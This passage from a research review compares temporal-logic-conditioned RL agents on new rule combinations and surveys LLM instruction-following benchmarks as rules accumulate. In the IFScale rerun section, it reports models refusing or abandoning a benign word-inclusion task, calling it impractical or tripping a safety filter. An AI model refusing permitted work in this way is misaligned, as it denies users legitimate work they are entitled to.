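| GenZ-LTL | one subgoal, drawn into the agent's view | a program |
| SemLTL | scores for letters and pairs of letters | a program computes the scores, a network weighs them |

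### When the first step depends on the second

A policy that is given only one subgoal can lack information it needs. Abate and colleagues demonstrate this with two rooms that the agent can enter only by one-way conveyor belts. Each room has a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. Half the time, the task is to get a parcel and then the hammer, F (*parcel* ∧ F *hammer*), and the other half it is to get a parcel and then the wrench.

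In both tasks, an agent that works through subgoals one by one is first told to reach a parcel. If it chooses the hammer room with probability p, it succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 50% for any p. More training can't raise this limit, because the policy never receives information that distinguishes the two tasks. Without its scores for pairs, SemLTL reaches the same limit, because the two tasks have identical trueness changes until the agent has a parcel. With those scores, it learns to choose the right room every time. Vaezipoor and colleagues made the same point earlier, using doors that lock behind the agent.

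The 50% limit applies only to this layout. With three rooms and three equally likely tools, the limit would be one third. If the belts ran both ways, the agent would only lose time.

The formula F *a* ∧ (¬*c* U *b*) can cause a similar problem. Suppose the nearest *a* is in a room that the agent can enter freely but can leave only by crossing a *c*. If it goes there first, it can never reach *b* without breaking the rule. If it visits *b* first, it may then cross *c*, so it can safely enter the room and leave again. GenZ-LTL compares "reach *a*, avoid *c*" with "reach *b*, avoid *c*" and may well choose *a* because it is closer. DeepLTL compares complete paths, so its value function can learn that the path starting with *a* cannot satisfy the formula.

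Decomposition gives the network much less to learn. With twelve letters that never coincide, a subgoal is one letter to reach and any selection of the other eleven to avoid, so there are 12 × 2¹¹, or 24,576, possible subgoals, but about 604 million two-step sequences of them. A policy trained on two-step sequences gets input unlike its training data when a formula requires ten steps, while GenZ-LTL gets ten subgoals of the kind it was trained on, one at a time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted, but they suspect that the main difficulty is the many combinations of propositions, not the structure of the formula. That is plausible for open grids and floors, where the agent can usually recover from a poor first choice, but less plausible for buildings with one-way doors.

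### What all six systems assume

All six rely on a known labelling function, and Vaezipoor and colleagues state that theirs is noise-free. Labelling errors could have lasting effects, because the program that tracks progress cannot check the labels. If a detector reports *b* when the agent has only come close to it, progression deletes ¬*c* U *b*, and the policy then treats every *c* as harmless. If the detector misses a *c*, the agent continues with a task it has already failed. StructLTL also requires advance knowledge of which combinations of propositions can occur.

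Jackermeier and colleagues list the labelling function as a limitation of both their system and its predecessors. They suggest learning it from camera images or other sensor data, or using large pretrained models as detectors.

The systems also assume a fixed set of propositions. LTL2Action identifies each proposition by its place in a list, so a network trained on twelve letters could not handle a thirteenth. In preliminary experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues described propositions by their features instead, and their agent could then handle some objects it had never seen. GenZ-LTL partly avoids this limit when it can redraw the agent's view, because a program can mark a new colour "reach" or "avoid" just as it marks the old ones. The robot must still sense the new colour in the same way as the others.

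## New combinations of rules, and how agents handle them

All six systems are meant to follow formulas that they never practised. A formula can be new in several ways, though, and an agent that copes with one kind of novelty may fail at another. Suppose the warehouse robot has trained on requests with up to three rules about blue, green, yellow and red zones. The operator could then give it:

- a new set of known rules: training included "visit blue" and "stay out of yellow", but never together
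- a larger set: the request has six rules, twice as many as any in training
- a new value in a known rule: the robot practised staying one metre from people and now has to stay two metres away
- a new rule: it mentions something that no training rule mentioned, such as a purple zone, or has an unfamiliar form, such as "whenever you enter red, go to the washing station afterwards"

A set of rules larger than any in training is also a new combination. If an agent trained on smaller sets fails on six rules, the cause may therefore be the number of rules, the unfamiliar combination, or both.

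### Systematicity and productivity

The distinction between new sets of rules and larger sets comes from an argument about the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988). Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They also discussed productivity, the capacity to understand indefinitely many sentences, including ones longer than any heard before. They objected that a neural network might happen to have these properties, but its design did not guarantee them. An agent needs systematicity to follow a new set of known rules, and it also needs productivity to follow a larger set.

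In *Compositionality Decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020) tested systematicity and productivity separately. They trained networks to carry out string operations such as reversing or repeating. To test systematicity, they used pairs of operations that they had kept out of training. To test productivity, they used longer sequences of operations than any in training. The best network, a transformer, lost accuracy on the unseen pairs and lost more on the longer sequences.

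The best-known early result was negative. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "walk left twice", each with the sequence of actions it stands for. When they chose the training commands at random, recurrent networks got more than 99% of the remaining commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command with the other verbs. These networks failed on almost all the longer commands with "jump", even though "jump twice" works exactly like "walk twice". When the test commands required longer action sequences than the training commands, the best network got about a fifth right.

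Later methods did much better. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had a language model break each command into parts and solve them in order. The model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a network trained on a stream of small tasks with changing word meanings had learned to use new words like "jump" systematically but still failed on longer sequences. In the original experiments, near-perfect scores on randomly chosen new commands did not predict success on new combinations, so testing agents only on random new commands can overestimate how well they handle new combinations.

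### What counts as new to the network

Vaezipoor and colleagues draw tasks, each written as a formula, from sets of up to about 10³⁹. An agent trained on a million formulas would have seen one in 10³³ of them, so practically every test formula is new to it. But if the test formulas come from the same distribution as the training formulas, the test is equivalent to SCAN's random split.

An operator can also write a new formula that gives the network only inputs covered in training. GenZ-LTL splits a formula of any length into subgoals and passes them to its network one at a time. With four colours that never overlap, there are only 4 × 2³, or 32, possible subgoals, and training draws from all of them. The program that splits the formula follows the rules of logic, so it doesn't have to generalise. LTL2Action gives its network the whole formula, so the network itself has to generalise to new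 formulas.

Researchers usually train these agents on short formulas and test them on long ones. Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on random sequences of up to twelve. It kept high success rates and did better than the methods it was compared with, although longer sequences were harder. In such tests, the combination is new, but the formula is also longer and the agent needs more time. To isolate the effect of a new combination, researchers would have to withhold certain pairs of rules from training and test those pairs at the same length, as Hupkes and colleagues did with string operations. None of the comparisons below does this.

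### From two conditions to three

Jackermeier and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a direct test. In their warehouse environment, an agent moves between region A, region B and a door, and can carry a crate, a vase or both. They trained three systems on formulas that joined at most two conditions with ∧, such as *crate* ∧ *region A*, and tested them on formulas that joined three. GenZ-LTL ran without its redrawn view, which can't be used in this environment.

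Three of the six tasks require the agent to bring both objects to a certain place. For region A, the formula is F (*crate* ∧ *vase* ∧ *region A*). The other three also require it to put both objects down before it leaves. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten training runs of each system.

| Task | Place | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bring both objects | region A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
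| bring both objects | region B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| bring both objects | door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| bring both and put them down | region A | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| bring both and put them down | region B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| bring both and put them down | door | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

A low score here doesn't have to mean that the new combination caused the failure, because the task may simply be hard. One of the six tasks allows a check. Putting both objects down in region B also appears in the paper's main experiment, where training did include conjunctions of three:

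| System | Trained on up to three conditions | Trained on up to two |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| StructLTL | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Only DeepLTL's drop is clearly larger than the margin of error. GenZ-LTL failed this task about a fifth of the time even with the relevant practice, so novelty explains at most part of its failure rate.

The difference probably comes from how the systems represent a condition. DeepLTL lists the labels that satisfy it. The label {*crate*, *vase*, *region A*} appeared in training because it satisfies *crate* ∧ *vase*, but always as one of several acceptable labels. StructLTL adds up its vectors for *crate*, *vase* and *region A*, and its training included each of them in other pairs. StructLTL also handled a conjunction with two negations, although its training formulas had at most one per conjunction. Putting both objects down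 requires two because it means being in the region with neither object.

When Jackermeier and colleagues replaced this encoder with a recurrent network that reads the formula symbol by symbol, the agent learned simple formulas but stopped improving as training moved on to more complex ones. This is consistent with the SCAN results, although they ran the comparison on the main tasks and not on the withheld conjunctions.

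StructLTL's result is good evidence for a narrow claim. The step from two conditions to three is the smallest possible increase, and if the three places never overlap, *crate*, *vase* and *region A* are the only three conditions that can be true together. More importantly, F (*crate* ∧ *vase* ∧ *region A*) is one rule with a three-part condition. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can make three things true at the same moment, but not whether it can keep three separate rules over a whole trip, because StructLTL uses a program to combine separate rules.

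### Harder formulas and longer chains

For separate rules, the broadest comparison is by Guo and colleagues, who ran five systems on sixteen formulas. Eight came from earlier work. The other eight, which they wrote themselves, have longer sequences and more prohibitions. One of the harder formulas for LetterWorld is

¬(*j* ∨ *b* ∨ *d*) U (*a* ∧ (¬*c* U (*f* ∧ F (*g* ∧ (¬*d* U *e*))))).

The agent has to reach *a* without touching *j*, *b* or *d*, then *f* without touching *c*, then *g*, and finally *e* without touching *d*. The other environment, ZoneEnv, is a walled floor where a robot with distance sensors drives between coloured zones. The comparison includes the systems already described and GCRL-LTL, which uses a heuristic to pick a path through the automaton and then pursues the subgoals along it in order. Each table cell gives the success rate, followed by the violation rate.

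| System | LetterWorld, simpler | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, simpler | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.01 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.90 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.00 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.09 |
| LTL2Action | 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.16 / 0.13 |

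These figures are averages over four formulas. For LTL2Action on the harder ZoneEnv formulas, they are calculated from the individual results and differ slightly from the averages the paper reports, 0.12 and 0.17.

Every system did worse on the harder formulas, but GenZ-LTL lost only one to three points. Most of the additional failures of RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL involved no violation. On the harder ZoneEnv formulas, RAD-embeddings failed in 30% of trials but almost never broke a prohibition, so most of its failures were timeouts. Its successful trials took 647 of the 1,000 allowed steps on average, compared with 270 on the simpler formulas. An agent that wanders a little on the way to each goal can finish a short request in time but not a long one, so its compliance falls as requests grow, even if it has no difficulty combining the rules.

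GenZ-LTL's advantage over DeepLTL on the simpler formulas may be smaller than it appears. Abate and colleagues tested DeepLTL on three of the same LetterWorld formulas and measured success rates of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, while Guo and colleagues measured 0.87, 0.91 and 0.81. GenZ-LTL scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.96 on those formulas, so its advantage nearly disappears when compared with the higher DeepLTL figures. Guo and colleagues may have measured lower rates because they always had the agent take its preferred action, which can trap it in a loop. They found that DeepLTL succeeded more often in LetterWorld when it chose actions partly at random, but also broke more prohibitions.

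Guo and colleagues also tested chains of subgoals in ZoneEnv, with twice the usual time limit. The longest chain required twelve visits in a fixed order, with no prohibitions. GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate as the chains grew, while the success rates of DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL fell faster. LTL2Action did better than those two, which the researchers attribute to the simple structure of such formulas. In the chains with prohibitions, GenZ-LTL had almost no violations. The longest of these has a nominal length of ten, but that count includes the prohibitions, so the agent had only five places to reach.

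By the product rule, an agent that completes each subgoal 99% of the time will complete only 89% of chains of twelve, so some decline on longer chains is unavoidable. To show that an agent handles long chains badly, researchers would need to show that its success rate falls more than its rate on single subgoals implies.

### When one subgoal affects another

In the environments that Guo and colleagues used, visiting one zone does not change the others. Jackermeier and colleagues changed this in a version of ZoneEnv where all the green zones disappear as soon as the agent enters a purple one. The agent can then satisfy F *purple* ∧ F *green* only by going to green first.

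GenZ-LTL gets no information about later subgoals, so it can't take this into account. The zones are in random positions, and the agent tends to go to whichever target is easier to reach. If that amounts to choosing randomly among the available subgoals, it should succeed half the time on this request, and a quarter of the time on a request where it has to pass up purple twice in a row, with one alternative each time. The table compares these predictions with the measured success rates.

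| Request | Predicted for GenZ-LTL | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F *purple* ∧ F *green* | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| F *purple* ∧ F *green* ∧ F *yellow* ∧ F *red* | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| F (*yellow* ∨ *purple* ∨ *red*) ∧ (¬*yellow* U *green*) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| (¬*red* U (*yellow* ∧ F *green*)) ∧ F *purple* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| F *purple* ∧ F (*red* ∧ F (*yellow* ∧ (¬*red* U *green*))) | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

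In the third request, the agent can start with green, red or purple, and only purple is a mistake. In the last request, it has to choose red, then yellow, then green over purple, so its chance of success is (1/2)³.

The predictions are within two points of every measured rate. GenZ-LTL is therefore very good at each subgoal but no better than chance at ordering them. Its success depends on how many times it has to pass up purple, not on the number of rules. It still succeeds half the time when it has to visit all four colours in any order, because only the order of green and purple matters.

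DeepLTL and StructLTL do receive information about later subgoals. They also trained in this environment on two-step sequences, which can include purple followed by green, so they could have learned that this order fails. Their scores on the first request therefore don't show that they can handle a new combination. StructLTL's 0.81 on the last request is more impressive, because that request has four steps and the agent must avoid purple during three of them.

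The two papers' results don't conflict. GenZ-LTL does best where subgoals don't affect each other, and each research group tested its own system in environments that suit it.

### Eight rules at once

Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL on tasks with up to eight simultaneous reaction rules, the most rules in these comparisons. The agent has to reach a goal *g*, and under each rule, if it meets a trigger *t* on the way, it must later reach *r*₁ or *r*₂. With a single rule, the formula is (*t* → F (*r*₁ ∨ *r*₂)) U *g*. SemLTL's training formulas included no reaction rules, so both the form and the number of the rules were new to it.

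| Tasks | SemLTL | LTL2Action | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 5 rules | 1.00 | 0.86 | no action in time |
| LetterWorld, 8 rules | 1.00 | 0.74 | no action in time |
| ZoneEnv, 5 rules | 0.99 | 0.87 | no action in time |
| ZoneEnv, 8 rules | 0.98 | 0.74 | no action in time |

DeepLTL didn't choose its first action within the 600-second limit, because it has to list the paths through the automaton before it moves. The timeout is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't measure how well the network would follow eight rules.

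SemLTL scored very well with eight unfamiliar rules, but in the average trial most of those rules never came into play. A reaction rule has no effect until its trigger occurs. Abate and colleagues don't report how often triggers occurred, but with eight rules the agent built only about three automaton states per trial, including one for the start and one for the finish. A trigger normally leads to a new state because it adds an obligation to the formula, so the agent met on average about one trigger situation per trial or fewer.

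SemLTL's input may even lead it to avoid triggers. The one-rule formula starts with a trueness score of 0.5. After a trigger, the agent has to satisfy F (*r*₁ ∨ *r*₂) as well as the original formula, which lowers the score to 0.25. In training, the letters that lowered the score were mostly forbidden ones, so an agent that has learned to avoid such letters can also avoid triggers and head straight for the goal. Avoiding triggers complies with the rules, just as a robot that never enters the red zone never has to visit the washing station, but it isn't evidence that the agent can respond to eight triggers.

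A second family of tasks makes this kind of avoidance impossible. The agent has to visit one trigger repeatedly, and the response to a trigger can itself be another trigger. With five rules, SemLTL completed an average of 3.1 rounds in LetterWorld and 3.7 in ZoneEnv, and built about seven automaton states per trial, so it clearly did trigger the rules. With six rules, it completed 2.5 and 1.4 rounds. These results are better evidence that SemLTL can follow rules of a form it never practised. But it is hard to tell from them whether compliance falls as rules are added, because each round may also take longer. DeepLTL could run only the smallest tasks, which had three rules, and completed 5.3 rounds in LetterWorld, close to SemLTL's 5.6.

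LTL2Action's decline also has more than one possible cause. In LetterWorld, Abate and colleagues trained it only on sequences of up to three steps with a letter to avoid at each step, so reaction rules were new to it too. Results on tasks that offer several alternative sequences joined by "or" suggest that it struggles with unfamiliar formulas even when they are not demanding. Adding an alternative to a formula never makes it harder to satisfy, yet LTL2Action's success rate in LetterWorld was 0.59 with two alternatives, 0.57 with three and 0.42 with four. SemLTL scored 0.99 each time. This is only weak evidence, because the tasks are separate random draws and LTL2Action's results in ZoneEnv show no such trend (0.42, 0.66 and 0.44). If the effect is real, LTL2Action's compliance falls on long formulas partly because it has difficulty processing them.

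### New values and new propositions

In the six systems, a proposition is just a name that is true or false, so nothing in the network's input shows that "within one metre of a person" and "within two metres of a person" are related. A new distance is therefore a new proposition. A parameterised predicate would keep the distance as a separate number, so a network could treat two metres as similar to one, much as a UVFA treats neighbouring goals as similar. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends formula-conditioned agents to such predicates. Jackermeier and colleagues consider that problem separate from their own, which is how to represent the structure of a formula.

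Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on new propositions by training it in ZoneEnv with four colours and then adding up to six more without retraining. Each request required the agent to reach three zones in order and avoid two colours on the way to each.

| Colours | Success | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (as in training) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

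The rival systems fail when even a single colour is replaced, such as blue with red. GenZ-LTL succeeds because here too its program handles the change, relabelling the new colours before the network receives the view.

That solution depends on someone supplying a detector for purple. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) removes the need for ready-made detectors. While the agent learns its policy, a second module learns which observations correspond to which propositions, using only the formulas and the agent's trajectories. The agent can then follow formulas it has never seen. But the module learns what a proposition means from tasks that mention it, so it presumably couldn't recognize a proposition that first appears after training.

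Relabelling also doesn't help with rules about things the agent senses in a different way, such as its speed or heading. Guo and colleagues say that adapting to such rules without retraining is an open challenge.

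## How language models fare as instructions accumulate

Most formula-following agents rely on a program to track their progress, but a language model normally has to track its rules itself. The first tests of this ability used prompts with only a few rules, and later tests have used thousands.

### From one rule to a dozen

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews the history of these tests. The first systematic one was IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each prompt contains one to three rules that a program can check. FollowBench then added up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time, and used a strong language model to judge the responses. Almost all of the 13 models it tested did worse with five constraints than with one. Later, Harada and colleagues tested up to ten rules, and Vasileva tested up to twelve.

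By 2025, IFEval had become fairly easy. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 87% for GPT-4o. IFBench, a newer test with less familiar rules, still separates models clearly. The scores listed by the research institute Ai2 for spring 2026 models range from 83% for Grok 4.20 down to 54–59% for the leading Claude models.

### Up to 500 required words

Testing much longer lists requires a kind of rule that can be repeated hundreds of times without causing contradictions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) uses "include this exact word". In its benchmark, IFScale, models must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500. The words come from company filings, with preference given to those that were hard for a small model to predict. A program searches the report for each exact word, so "accountable"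 doesn't count as "accountability".

They tested 20 models, with five runs for each list length. The table gives the average percentage of required words that six of the models included, as published in July 2025.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high effort) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
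| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more, then fell and became less consistent from run to run ("threshold decay"). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined fairly steadily ("linear decay"). GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and then levelled off at low accuracy ("exponential decay").

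Llama 4 Scout, an example of the third shape, included about 27 words when the list had 50, 27 when it had 100, 23 when it had 250 and 34 when it had 500. The percentage of words it included fell because the list grew while the number it included stayed roughly the same.

The sharp drop in some reasoning models' scores may also be due to their using less computation on longer lists. When given 250 required words, o4-mini took 436 seconds on average and included 87% of them. With 500, it took 29 seconds and included 34%, so its score at 500 may understate what it can do. The o3 reports were also short, at about 1,500 tokens for 500 required words.

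Position in the list mattered most at intermediate lengths. When the list had 100 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed words in the last third 2.7 times as often as words in the first third. With a list of 500 words, the ratio was 1.4. Putting the most important rules first therefore helps less once a model is missing rules throughout the list.

All these figures are per-rule rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4% with 100 required words, so its average report lacked one or two of them. If the omissions were independent, only about 20% of its reports would have included all 100.

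### The same test a year later

These scores went out of date quickly. Arize's May 2026 article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun of IFScale. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published its code and data. It first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were within 3 percentage points of the original scores for short lists and within about 10 points for lists of 500 words.

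The newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits:

- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** began to miss words at around 750 and left out nearly half of them at 2,000.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** included about half of the words at 5,000.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** did very well up to 5,000 but became erratic beyond that.
- **GPT-5.5** included 99% of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

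Some failures were of a new kind. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and output a polite message that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to start, apparently because combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" triggered a safety filter. Arize still had to retry many prompts after removing the suspicious words.

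The curves for different models therefore don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-5.5's abandoned reports counted against it, while the curve for Opus includes only the times it answered. The original study also retried refusals. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the whole project, so individual points on these two models' curves are based on few reports.

Even so, the improvement is much too large to be noise. In under a year, the best models went from missing about a third of 500 required words to missing almost none. They still don't reliably include every word on the longest lists, where a report with 99% of 5,000 words leaves out 50.

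### What a required word tests

In temporal logic, a required word is an "eventually" rule. The model can satisfy it anywhere in the text, and nothing it writes later can undo that. Required words also rarely conflict with each other, because the model can add a sentence to fit one in. IFScale is therefore a good test of whether a model can keep track of a long list, but it doesn't test rules that restrict every sentence, fix the length of the text or apply only under certain conditions. Arize likewise cautions that its results don't prove that models will follow every kind of instruction in a long prompt.

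A few rules of other kinds can make a large difference. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included these five rules: a word-count range, a fixed number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each remaining rule required or banned a particular word. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule, based on 160 essays for each model at each number of rules (July 2026).

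| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At 80 rules, four of 800 essays followed every rule. Part of the apparent conflict with Arize's results comes from this all-or-nothing measure. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 in less than 2% of its essays if failures are independent.

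The measure is only part of the explanation, however. Eliav checked the five fixed rules separately and found that full compliance with them also reached the floor by 80 rules. With ten rules in total, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten in 94% of its essays, so it must have followed these five together at least that often. The five rules were the same at 80, so the added words must have made them harder to follow. The word count is the most likely problem, because a short essay has little room for dozens of prescribed words, whereas an IFScale report has no length limit.

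Eliav also varied how the prompt presented the rules. Markdown formatting had no reliable advantage over plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt, which a developer writes, to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-rule rate by 6.6 points at 160 rules and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7 points. Gemini Flash also did much worse when the rules came as flowing prose or a table. In many of those cases, it returned only a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

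### Rules from practice

People who build applications on language models write long prompts about tone, format and procedure, and rarely need a report to contain 500 particular words. Three benchmarks use rules like the ones in these prompts.

For AgentIF, Qi and colleagues collected the system prompts of 50 real applications, including the coding assistant Cursor, and added user requests. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,645 expert-written prompts and conversations, each with a list of up to 20 criteria. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 tasks that require tools, which are programs the model can call to look things up or carry out actions. Each task has about seven types of rule, such as a maximum number of calls, a required order or a format for the final answer.

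| Benchmark | Published | Best model | Best full-compliance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentIF | May 2025 | QwQ-32B | 27.2% |
| CCTU | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 18.2% (must also solve the task) |
| AdvancedIF | July 2026 | GPT-5 | 77.9% |

The three scores do not form a single trend. AgentIF tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. AdvancedIF includes only prompts that had already made a model fail, so it is harder than an ordinary sample of requests. CCTU's low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves, so a better measure of compliance is the share of tasks in which a model broke at least one rule. That share was above 50% for every model and reached 87% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

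In AgentIF, how often models followed a rule depended heavily on the kind of rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, which followed the largest share of rules overall (59.8%), followed 81% of those conveyed through examples, but only 43% of those about tools and 38% of the conditional ones. To find out why conditional rules were so hard, Qi and colleagues took the ones that models had failed and removed the "if" part, so that the rule always applied. In more than 30% of cases the model then complied, so it had misjudged whether the condition held. In the remaining cases it still failed.

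If a model had a 60% chance of following each of twelve rules, independently of the others, it would follow all twelve only 0.2% of the time, compared with the 27% that the best models achieved. But AgentIF's averages combine short instructions with very long ones, and Qi and colleagues leave out conditional rules that never came into force. Full compliance was close to zero for instructions of more than 6,000 words. The scores may also be too high, because GPT-4o judged whether many of the rules were followed, and it missed most of the broken rules in the comparison by Harada and colleagues.

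CCTU also tests whether models can correct themselves. After every step, a program checks whether the model has followed the rules and reports any violations back to it. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. If corrected violations don't count as failures, Opus's score rises from 14.8% to 34.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 24.5%. GPT-5.2 is therefore the better choice when a violation can't be undone, and Opus when a program can catch the violation before it does harm.

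Models most often violated limits on the number of tool calls and requirements for the content of the final answer. Ye and colleagues suspect that models exceed the call limits because training rewards them for eventually completing a task, however many attempts they need. More reasoning did not consistently help. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 became better at limiting its calls to specific tools but worse at limiting its total number of calls.

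### Rules over a 50-turn conversation

A user who asks for short answers at the start of a conversation usually wants them to stay short. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following such rules over simulated conversations of 50 turns. They took 1,446 rules from real chats, such as "don't use any pronouns", and removed those that models tend to follow without being asked. At each turn, a language model judged whether the answer followed every rule then in force. The table shows how far full compliance fell between the first and last turns, both for the average of eleven models and for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

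| Rules | Average fall | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| one, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% combines two effects, because those conversations begin with one rule and end with three. Once all three rules applied, models still did worse than when they had received all three at the start, even though some of the rules were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models struggle to remember the earlier rules or to combine them with the new ones.

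Replacing a rule with a new one brought compliance back to its first-turn level, so the length of the conversation alone can't explain the decline. How long a rule has been in force matters, although compliance with replacement rules fell faster than compliance with the first rule.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the falls. When a conversation became too long for a model's input, the oldest messages dropped out, so some models may have lost a rule from the first turn. This can't explain the 27% fall with random changes, because every active rule in that setting appeared within the last 15 turns. The judge also wrongly rejected about 12% of compliant answers in a separate check. If it erred independently on each rule, a perfectly compliant model would score 88% with one rule and 69% with three. These errors could account for part of the fall when rules are added, but not for a fall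 while the number of rules stays the same.

### Separating number, type and duration

A test must keep the rules alike to isolate the effect of how many there are. Kutomanov did this in October 2026 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The rules could not conflict, and a program could determine the right answer for every word. Based on about 640,000 replacements, Kutomanov estimates that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When it had to replace every word in the text, it could handle only 18 or 19. The number of rules and how often they apply therefore each affect accuracy.

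The effect of rule type is easiest to see in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested in two different ways. In IFScale, a preview version of the model included 82% of 100 required words. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, published in August 2026, Anand and Chattaraj gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to twenty mixed rules about format, length, wording, structure and content. It followed 82% of the rules when given five and 43% when given twenty, so five mixed rules were about as hard for it as a hundred required words. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of twenty rules and GPT-5-mini followed 20%. Compliance fell least for rules about wording and most for rules about format and length.

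Contradictions between rules explain some of this. Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random from a pool of 22 without removing impossible combinations, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs can't be satisfied together. A prompt with twenty rules contains about twelve such pairs on average, while a prompt with five usually contains one or none. An answer in JSON, a data format for programs, can't satisfy nine of the other rules, so choosing JSON can break almost half the rules on the list.

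Some rules are also harder to follow than others, even when nothing contradicts them. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o always gave its text a title when that was the only rule, but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided forbidden keywords in 99.9% of cases but hit a target readability range in only 54%.

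Rewriting the prompt can recover some of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the rules by type, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's per-rule rate by 11 percentage points but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. They suggest that stronger models already organise the rules this way as they read the prompt.

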